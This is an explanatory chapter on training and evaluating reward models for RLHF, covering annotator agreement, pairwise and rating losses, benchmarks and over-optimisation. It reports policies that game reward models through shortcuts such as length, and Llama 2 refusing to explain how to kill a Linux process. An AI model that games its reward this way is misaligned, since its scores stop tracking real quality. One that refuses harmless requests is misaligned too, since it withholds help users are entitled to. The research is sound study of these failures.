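For InstructGPT, OpenAI found that two annotators picked the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. Its reward models matched new labels from the annotators they were trained on about as often, at 72 per cent. Lambert put the range for reward models in early 2024 at 65 to 75 per cent. Disagreement between annotators limits how high these figures can go, which makes them look poor for a classifier.

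Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability a, independently and on every pair. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two annotators agree on 73 per cent of pairs, and they make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every pair, each labels about 84 per cent of pairs correctly. A perfect reward model would then match only 84 per cent of the labels, because the other 16 per cent are mistakes. The ceiling is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. Annotators who were unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest would also agree 73 per cent of the time, but no model could match more than 73 per cent of their labels on average. These cases are the extremes, so the ceiling is between 73 and 84 per cent. A reward model that matches 65 per cent of labels therefore has room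 to improve, while one that matches 75 per cent may have almost none, whatever loss its developers use.

Collecting several votes per pair raises the maximum achievable accuracy if annotators make occasional mistakes. Three annotators who are each right 84 per cent of the time produce the right majority 93 per cent of the time. When preferences are evenly split on a pair, the majority is still equally likely to choose either answer.

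A reward model's agreement with human labels also depends on how different the two answers are. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. A reward model trained with the plain pairwise loss matched 79.1 per cent of the labels where the annotator found the chosen answer significantly better, but only 54.5 per cent, close to chance, where the annotator found it negligibly better or was unsure. The average was 62.5 per cent, and the same model would have scored higher on a test set with more clear-cut pairs.

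In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge most of their pairs. Each annotator marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers did not allow ties because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Agreement was 0.489 on a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Annotators therefore often differed about the direction or the strength of a preference.

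The researchers then kept the three most similar votes on each pair. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these votes were far apart, and the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, though removing the votes that disagree is bound to raise agreement. The effect on the trained model is better evidence that the filtering helped. When the researchers put the widely disputed pairs back, their best model's score on RewardBench fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Averaging all the votes instead of the three closest lowered it further, to 92.3.

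### Two good answers, two bad ones, or one of each

In one of several worked examples in the guidelines for these annotators, the prompt asks for four ways to increase the emission of oxygen, in a list lettered in lower case starting from d. One answer does this. The other uses capital letters and claims that more respiration releases more oxygen. The guidelines call the first answer much better. A reward model can learn from such a pair that following instructions and getting facts right both matter, but the label doesn't separate the two.

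Another example has two correct explanations of photosynthesis, one of which is slightly better under the guidelines because of its formatting and a few extra facts. Since both are correct, correctness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as it did in the toy model with two correct answers of different lengths. From many such pairs, a reward model learns what readers prefer among good answers. It needs to learn this once the policy rarely makes gross errors, but it can't learn from these pairs that a plain correct answer is better than a polished wrong one.

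In a third example, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Annotators could reject both answers, and the researchers excluded those votes. If an annotator had been forced to choose, the pairwise loss would have pushed up the score of a false answer just as it does for a true one. Pairs of bad answers can still be useful when one mistake is clearly less serious, such as a slip in the last line of a proof compared with a proof that makes no sense, though the label doesn't show that the preferred answer is also wrong.

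The same annotation project also collected a helpfulness rating for each answer on a five-point scale. The correlation between the strength of a preference and the difference in ratings was 0.90, but annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal ratings. Comparisons pick up differences smaller than one step on the scale, but they don't show whether both answers are good or both are bad, as ratings do.

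### Length and style as shortcuts

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also explained their choices in writing. A language model classified the explanations and found that 61 per cent discussed correctness or completeness, 24 per cent discussed length or detail, and 6 per cent discussed style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. These figures cover only the reasons annotators wrote down, and an annotator may find a long answer more complete without thinking about its length.

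Length and formatting are shortcuts for a reward model because they are easy to detect in any text, while detecting a factual error requires knowledge of the subject. If longer answers win 60 per cent of the time in the data, preferring the longer answer lowers the loss on pairs that the model can't otherwise judge. To counter this, the HelpSteer2 guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers.

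*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* reports that the standard model's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 88.4 to 47.8 per cent when the wrong answer was written in the more elaborate style.

Removing only the influence of length may not be enough. A method called ODIN trains one output for quality and another for length, so that developers can use the quality output alone. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tested it with a two-billion-parameter model on prompts unlike the training data, and scored the policy's answers with a larger "gold" reward model. The gold score rose modestly when ODIN picked the best of several answers, but it fell during PPO training against ODIN's scores, apparently because the policy had learned other ways to score well. The gold model was also trained on preference data, so it may share some of ODIN's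 biases.

### Llama 2's margin term

If annotators record how much better the chosen answer is, developers can put that information into the loss. The RLHF Book gives the version from Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻ − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Developers can set it from a graded comparison, as Meta did, or from the difference between two ratings. Meta tried a small margin, from 0 for the weakest preferences to 1 for the strongest, and a large one, from 0 to 3. The table shows agreement with annotators by preference strength.

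| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margin raised agreement most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 points, and slightly lowered it on the least clear ones. Average agreement improved by only half a point at most, even in the work that introduced the margin.

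Meta also found that the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, and that a larger margin did so more strongly. This follows from the formula, because the margin increases the best score gap. When annotators split three to one, a margin of 1 on every vote raises that gap from 1.10 to 1.78. Without a margin, a gap of 1.78 would mean that 86 per cent of annotators prefer the same answer, so the gap no longer has its Bradley-Terry meaning. Training also has no stopping point at m, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond it.

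Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A likely reason is that a large dataset already contains much of the information the margin added. If annotators nearly always prefer correct code to broken code but split over two styles of greeting, the conflicting labels keep the score gaps between greetings small without a margin. Meta also filtered out pairs with similar answers, which removed many of the weak preferences that needed different treatment from strong ones. For some prompts, it added a third answer, an edited version of the chosen one, which ranked above both originals.

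### Rating regression

Rating regression drops the comparison and trains the model to predict the rating r of a single answer:

loss = (s − r)²

If three annotators rate an answer 2, 3 and 4, a model trained to predict ratings has the lowest loss when it scores the answer 3. The ratings therefore set both the zero point and the scale of the model's scores. In HelpSteer2, a score near 4 means an answer is perfectly helpful and a score near 0 means it isn't helpful at all, whatever the prompt. By contrast, the best pairwise model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

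The weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. A strict annotator may give two answers 1 and 2 where a lenient one gives 3 and 4. They agree on which answer is better, but squared error treats their ratings as conflicting. Lambert remarked that ratings from 0 to 10 hadn't worked, possibly for this reason, though he didn't give a cause.

Later results show that rating regression can work well. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 92.0 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data. On the benchmark's Chat-Hard category, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models scored no more than 60 per cent after training on the ratings in the first HelpSteer dataset, but more than 80 per cent after training on those in HelpSteer2. Lambert's report is compatible with these results because the same method failed with one set of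 ratings and worked with another.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Earlier comparisons of the two objectives used different data for each. HelpSteer2-Preference collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and answers to try to settle which objective is better. After filtering, the dataset had 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs. Every model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

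The researchers tested the plain pairwise loss, the version with a margin, and a new version that they call scaled Bradley-Terry:

loss = −m log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Labeling a pair "much better" has the same effect as including it three times with the label "slightly better". The next table compares gradient sizes for a pair that annotators marked as much better.

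| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.020 |

The scaled loss concentrates on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, while much more of the margin loss's gradient comes from pairs the model already ranks correctly. The researchers add that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, so giving those pairs less weight should also reduce the effect of wrong labels.

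They searched over three learning rates for each method and obtained these RewardBench scores:

| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating regression, five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Rating regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain pairwise loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Pairwise loss with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
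| Scaled pairwise loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then plain pairwise | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then pairwise with margin | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled pairwise | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best regression model beat the best pairwise model trained from scratch by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about half a point, and this difference is effectively a tie. The plain pairwise loss trailed regression by 1.5 points, which is less likely to be chance. But when Malik and colleagues repeated runs with identical settings, scores on a different benchmark differed by about a point. In the RewardBench comparison, the researchers also chose each model's checkpoint by its score on that benchmark, which makes all the figures somewhat too high and small differences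 less reliable.

The datasets also don't match exactly. Regression could use answers from pairs the researchers had excluded from pairwise training because annotators disagreed or were evenly divided. Regression training also ran for two epochs, while the pairwise models ran for one because they overfitted after that. With batches of 128 pairs, one epoch is only about 53 updates.

Given these caveats, the experiment doesn't show that either objective is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences. The scaled loss fits this explanation, since it recovered 1.2 of the 1.5 points. The margin loss fits it less well. It used the same preference strengths but gained nothing overall, so how the loss uses them evidently matters too.

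The highest scores came from using both kinds of label in sequence. Regression followed by the scaled loss reached 93.7. When the researchers instead used pairs derived from the ratings in the second stage, the score was 92.9, about the same as regression alone, so the separate comparisons added information that the ratings lacked. Reversing the order gave 92.2. The researchers suspect this is because a pairwise model's scores can start tens of points away from the regression targets, which lie between 0 and 4. They also extrapolated from the regression model's weights through those of the 93.7 model, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard at the time.

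The written reasons were less useful. A model that learned to write an annotator's explanation and then name the better answer scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The explanations were free-form and covered fewer than 7,000 tasks, so this result is weak evidence against explanations in general. The researchers also built the pairwise losses into DPO, where the differences between the losses disappeared. The three resulting policies scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with margins of error of nearly three points.

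### Strength without more human labels

Graded labels take extra work, so several teams have looked for the missing information elsewhere. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) set the margin from the reward model's own confidence instead of a human label. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed this idea in May 2025 for chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model keeps its language-model output layer, and the margin is

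m = SFT loss on the rejected answer − SFT loss on the chosen answer

A positive margin means that the model finds the chosen answer more natural to write, and the loss then demands a larger gap. If the model finds the rejected answer more natural, the margin is negative and the loss demands less, which weakens the effect of a label that may be wrong. The method also weakens correct labels on unusual answers. (The paper defines the SFT loss as a sum over tokens. Taken literally, this would make the margin depend mostly on which answer is longer, so an average per token would make more sense.)

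On held-out pairs about how well an answer fits a character's background, the plain pairwise model matched annotators' choices 56.5 per cent of the time. The adaptive margin raised this to 65.0 per cent. Adding a small SFT loss to preserve the model's writing ability raised it to 68.6, and adding training pairs that the reward model had selected or other language models had rewritten raised it to 69.4. The margin accounts for about two thirds of the reported 13-point gain, and the other two changes account for the rest.

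The gains were smaller on general data. With Skywork's preference pairs and a seven-billion-parameter model, the adaptive margin raised the RewardBench score from 87.4 to 90.5 and the JudgeBench score from 66.8 to 68.1. Most of the RewardBench gain came from reasoning, but accuracy on JudgeBench's mathematics questions fell from 85.7 to 75.0. Margins written by GPT-4o gave scores of 88.2 on RewardBench and 66.2 on JudgeBench. The adaptive margin uses no information from annotators about how strong a preference is, so its benefit must come from what the language model has already learned about good text.

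*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, from July 2025, trains one network with two heads on both objectives at once instead of in sequence. The first head learns from preference pairs with the pairwise loss, and the second learns from ratings of several qualities with squared error. The two datasets don't have to contain the same answers. The ratings are meant to make the shared hidden states represent qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, which should give the first head better features.

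Trained on 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, a two-billion-parameter joint model scored 71.0 on RewardBench with its pairwise head. A plain pairwise model scored 64.2, and one trained with a margin scored 66.1. With 400,000 pairs and a larger set of ratings by GPT models, the joint model scored 72.8 and the plain one 68.2. The rating head benefited even more from joint training, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 with a seven-billion-parameter model and 40,000 pairs.

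However, the plain pairwise model was not trained on the ratings, so part of the joint model's gain may come from the extra data. A fairer baseline combines the scores of two separate networks trained on the same two datasets. When each method picked the best of several answers to unfamiliar prompts, the joint model did better than the plain pairwise model, which did better than this baseline. Sharing a network seems to help beyond the benefit of extra labels, at least in that test.

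*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), published in February, changes the score itself. The model assigns a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9, using the output layer's probabilities for those digits. The chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's distribution:

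P(chosen wins) = Σ p⁺(i) × p⁻(j), over all i greater than j

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer's rating is higher than the rejected answer's. Suppose the chosen answer gets a 7 or a 5 with equal probability, and the rejected answer gets a 6 or a 4. A 7 is always higher and a 5 is higher half the time, so the probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.288. The final score is the average rating, which is 6 for the chosen answer and 5 for the rejected one. A wide distribution of ratings can represent uncertainty about a single answer, which an ordinary score cannot.

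Without more labels, this loss still pushes every chosen answer towards 9 and every rejected answer towards 1, even if both are good. The researchers therefore label each answer good, normal or bad, which gives six kinds of pair. Training then favours ratings of 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. If both answers in a pair are good, the rejected one should end up near 7 instead of 1. The labels also add the distinction missing from the Singapore example, where the better of two wrong answers would have been treated like any other winner.

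Replacing the new loss with the pairwise loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. That is a better estimate of the objective's effect than the 2.9 to 7.4 per cent in the abstract, which comes from comparisons with other reward models. The researchers also tested a seven-billion-parameter model on role-play answers, with this agreement on pairs:

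| Training | Role-play data only | General pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise loss | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Pairwise loss with margin | 71.0 | 75.3 |
| Distribution over ratings | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Distribution, with quality labels | 72.1 | 75.8 |

Adding general pairs helped every method more than any change of objective did. The quality labels helped consistently here, but on general benchmarks they changed the average by −0.3 to 0.7 points. The researchers suspect this was because an AI system assigned most of those labels and people made only simple corrections.

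The teams that proposed these methods measured the gains themselves, so the figures are provisional until other groups repeat the experiments. Results can differ between groups. Tests of the simpler margin term found an improvement of half a point in Llama 2, none in HelpSteer2-Preference and about two points in small models on RewardBench.

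## How to tell whether a reward model is good

While a reward model trains, developers usually watch the loss, the mean score gap and the agreement on held-out pairs. None of these shows how well a policy will learn from the scores. For example, two reward models can both have 100 per cent agreement on held-out pairs, one with gaps of 0.01 and the other with gaps of 3. If a policy starts out writing the better of two answers half the time and is trained with a penalty strength λ of 1, the earlier formula for two answers gives the best policy under each model. It writes the better answer 50.2 per cent of the time with the small gaps and 95.3 per cent of the time with the large ones.

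The two models do differ in loss (0.688 against 0.049) and in mean gap, but multiplying the small gaps by 300 fixes this by making them equal to the large ones. Rescaling doesn't help in a slightly more realistic case, where a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Bunched model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| A, good | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B, mediocre | 2.99 | 0.00 |
| C, gibberish | −3.00 | −3.00 |

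Both models rank all three pairs correctly, and both have a mean gap of 4. If the test set contains each pair equally often, the loss is 0.231 for the bunched model and 0.033 for the even one. If only 2 per cent of the test pairs compare A with B, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the bunched model has the lower loss, at 0.016 against 0.026. But a policy that has been through SFT rarely writes gibberish, so in practice it produces A or B, and the bunched model scores A barely higher than B.

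### Fitted to rank, used to steer

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses those predictions to choose actions. The predictions can improve on average without improving the choices if the remaining errors fall in the situations that matter. In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to rank a fixed set of answers, then use it to train a policy that writes new ones. The policy's only reward comes from that model, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the environment returns a true reward.

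Lambert and Calandra divide the process into reward model training, policy training and evaluation of the finished chatbot, and note that no calculation connects the three. Developers instead assume that a policy is improving as long as its score rises, and that a reward model with good held-out agreement is suitable to maximise. Each stage can seem to go well while the result is poor. The paper's example is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a running program.

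They also criticise the common habit of spending extra computation to search for stable runs in which the score keeps rising. This makes a mismatch more likely, because a high score is not the real aim. DPO removes the step between reward model and policy, but choosing preference data and doing the evaluation remain as hard as before.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper without experiments, so it identifies the weak links but doesn't measure them. It places the difficulty outside the pairwise loss itself. A reward model can minimise that loss very well and still be a poor guide to new answers, because the loss is computed only on answers already collected.

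### Why a policy can learn slowly from a perfect ranking

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the link between reward model and policy mathematically. Its central quantity is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy. If a policy produces A and B equally often, the variance is 0.000025 under the bunched model and 2.25 under the even one.

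Their first theorem gives a minimum time for policy training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, averaged over the training prompts. A variance 90,000 times smaller, as in the example, makes the minimum about 45 times longer if everything else is equal. The theorem applies to raising true quality as well as the score.

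The reason is that policy training makes an answer more likely to the extent that it scores above the policy's average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, the gradient nearly vanishes. Razin and colleagues also prove that low variance in the scores makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly after a slow start.

A second theorem shows that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how fast a policy improves. For any starting policy, one reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make improvement arbitrarily slow, while another ranks almost every pair wrongly and produces fast improvement. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer far above all the others, whose order hardly matters once the policy has moved to that answer. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy.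 If a reward model distinguishes only between answers that a policy never writes, the policy can't learn from it, though another policy may learn from it very well.

The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The second and third also assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, which no language model has. The theory also fits some algorithms less well than others. For example, GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would restore the missing signal between A and B, along with any noise in it.

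For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters with RLOO, which doesn't need that division. They used scores from ArmoRM, the reward model that replaced annotators in earlier experiments, as the true quality. They trained five reward models with the pairwise loss on different mixtures of data. The mixtures differed in how many prompts had pairs of answers written by the policy and how many had pairs from UltraFeedback, which other models had written. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores shrunk and its ranking unchanged. The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale, so the variances below do not simply reflect larger numbers.

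| Reward model | Score variance | Agreement, policy's answers | Agreement, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Of the five trained models, the one trained on none of the policy's own answers has the highest agreement on UltraFeedback pairs, so a team testing on those pairs would pick it. But it has the lowest agreement and the lowest variance on the answers it would have to score during policy training. Policies trained with models of this kind learned poorly and tended to learn the wrong things.

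The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. One of the trained models did better than ArmoRM itself in the first couple of epochs, although ArmoRM defined true quality in this experiment. The advantage faded with longer training because quality under the trained models levelled off sooner and could then fall.

After one epoch, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance, −0.40 with agreement averaged over both kinds of answer, and 0.94 with an average of variance and agreement. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to have perfect agreement but low variance. The negative correlation is therefore not a reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model.

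A second experiment, with four public reward models and several starting policies, shows that high variance isn't enough. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose the most during policy training, but true quality did not, because the model was too often wrong about which answers were better. Which reward model improved true quality the most depended on the policy. Because variance affects how fast a policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction, a developer has to check both on answers from the policy being trained.

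### RewardBench and its successor

Public tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used one. It checks whether a reward model scores a chosen answer above one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Within a year, the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 94.1, which left little room to tell strong models apart. RewardBench also took its prompts from tests that developers use to judge finished chatbots, so a reward model that does well on it might seem useful partly because the questions are familiar.

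RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, has 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Most of the test requires a model to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, which is harder than a single comparison. If a model wins each comparison 90 per cent of the time, independently, it wins all three only 73 per cent of the time. Leading models score roughly 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

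The test has six domains, and Malik and colleagues established the right answers differently in each.

- Factuality (475 prompts) contains answers with subtle errors, and two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a demand such as avoiding the letter u, which a program can check.
- Mathematics (183) uses a majority vote among models' solutions, followed by a check by hand.
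- Safety (450) tests whether a reward model prefers a suitable refusal to answers that comply with a harmful request.
- Focus (495) sets an answer to the question against answers to slightly different questions.
- Ties (102) has questions with several correct answers.

For the rainbow question in Ties, suppose a reward model gives red 5, green 4.5, indigo 4 and brown 3.8. Every correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, so the model passes the accuracy part. But indigo scores only 0.2 above brown, while the correct answers differ by up to 1 point, so the model fails the part that compares gaps. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" far more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown". Doubling all the scores or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result, so this part of the test can fairly compare models that score on different scales.

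In the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 comes first with a score of 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scores 79.5, and the model in twenty-first place scores 72.5. Given the number of prompts, the average score has a standard error of about one point, so the test easily separates first place from twenty-first but hardly separates models with adjacent ranks.

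Some domains leave more room for improvement than others. Many of the top models score above 90 on Safety and Focus, but the leader scores only 66.3 on precise instructions, and most of the others score below 55. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8, 12 points above the leader. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may score higher. Developers may also have begun to tune their models to the test. This seems to have happened with the original RewardBench, since scores on the two tests match less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained.

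### A good score can mean little for policy training

Malik and colleagues also checked whether reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 are more useful. They had a fairly weak language model, Tülu 3 8B after SFT only, write 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 average and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They chose a weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice among them mattered little. The correlation therefore probably overstates what a team with a strong language model would gain from a better reward model.

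Policy training gave a very different result. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same Tülu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the runs.

| Reward model's base and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 8B, Tülu data, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
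| Tülu 8B, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 8B, Tülu data with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based model has the highest score on the test and picks the best answers, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. The overtrained model, from the sweep over epochs and learning rates, scores 23 points lower but improved the policy by six points. The successful reward models all started from the same model family as the policy and were trained on prompts like those in PPO. Among these, any score from about 50 upwards led to nearly the same final policy, so the test score was a useful warning only when it was very low.

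A weaker penalty didn't close the gap with the Llama-based models. The original RewardBench and other tests would have misled a team in the same way. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why ancestry matters so much. The third theorem of Razin and colleagues suggests a possible explanation: a reward model with a different ancestor may give the Tülu policy's answers scores that are too close together. But Malik and colleagues didn't report score variances, and the same reward models separated 16 Tülu answers well enough to pick good ones. The problem may instead begin later in training, once PPO has changed the answers the policy writes.

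### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation begins in that later stage, and selection explains part of it. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Measured in units of that standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will on average score about 2.5 above the mean, but its quality will be only about 1.25 above, because error accounts for half of its lead. In this example, the chosen answer's quality still rises as the number of answers grows. For it to fall, the errors must be larger or more harmful among extreme answers than among ordinary ones.

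*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data. Early in the policy's training, high-scoring answers are usually good, but for these rarer kinds of answer the score can depend mostly on shortcuts such as length.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of annotators, trained other reward models on its preferences, and then optimised policies against those models. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell past some point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the amount of preference data, but found no simple rule for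 its effect.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad and colleagues looked for that rule in September 2026. They begin with a simplified world in which the true qualities of all answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread τ. Annotators make M comparisons, a share p of all answers suits any given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its start. The gain in average quality then has a limit:

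gain ≤ τ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data set a limit because they include only so many answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the best of n normal draws is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The comparisons give no information about answers outside them. With p and τ both at 1, the limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

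The policy's divergence should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller divergence wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the divergence should increase by only about 2.3 units, whatever p is. The researchers also construct a case that comes within a factor of √2 of the limit when M and K are large, so the limit is fairly tight.

The proof covers every way of using the comparisons, so no other loss could do better than the pairwise loss in this simplified setting. Noisy labels don't change the limit, but getting close to it may take more comparisons.

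In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers used the pairwise loss to train Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and used each reward model to pick the best answer from increasingly large samples. They recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached at any sample size.

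For the smallest model, the peaks closely followed the square root of log M. This rule explained 99.2 per cent of their variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for a rule based on √M and 57.1 per cent for one based on M. Under the fitted rule, going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. The pattern also held for the larger models, and when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. With noise, the fits explained 94.7 to 96.3 per cent of the variation, somewhat below the range in the paper's abstract.

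The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the square root is less certain. A rule based on plain log M explained 99.0 per cent for the smallest model, and fitted slightly better than the square root when that model's labels were noisy. The square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger models with clean labels.

The researchers also varied only the number of prompts, keeping 300 pairs for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts. Each update of the weights uses 600 pairs, so that dataset allows one update, while the largest allows 500. A team with 300,000 prompts and one pair for each might see a different curve. The theory also explains the results only loosely. In its simplified world, comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, yet every answer in the experiment's test was new. The reward models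 must have generalised from text they had seen, and the theory represents this generalisation only through p.

The study didn't train a policy either. It picked the best answer from a sample, and it also reweighted existing answers to imitate an ideal policy with a KL penalty, which gave similar curves. Real PPO runs can fail in other ways, as they did with the Llama-based reward models.

Finding each peak required the gold scores, which real projects don't have. The reward model's own scores keep rising after quality starts to fall, so a team can find the peak only by pausing at intervals to have people compare new answers with earlier ones.

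## What open-source teams lack and what they do instead

Ten times as many comparisons improve a reward model only modestly, and comparisons are expensive. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and that some teams spend millions. The vendor typically delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The team usually discards more of the data in the first weeks than later, while it and the vendor are still settling the instructions. The data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, but a team doing this for the first time may see no improvement even as new batches arrive. Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

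Open-source teams face obstacles besides cost when they buy preference data. Vendors are short of annotators and favour large or famous customers, and teams have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. The default contract often forbids publishing what the team makes with the data, which is a problem for an open-source project. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

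Labs also want pairs of answers written by the model they are training, or by a closely related one. Lambert calls such data on-policy and acknowledges that the need for it is not well documented. The experiment by Razin and colleagues gives some controlled evidence for it, since reward models ranked a model's answers more accurately when they had trained on more pairs written by that model.

Preference pairs go out of date as the policy improves, because a pair shows the difference between two answers, which helps only if the policy might write something similar. Example answers for SFT go out of date more slowly, because a good answer remains worth imitating whoever wrote it. Changing the loss wouldn't solve the problem, since ratings of old answers would go out of date in the same way.

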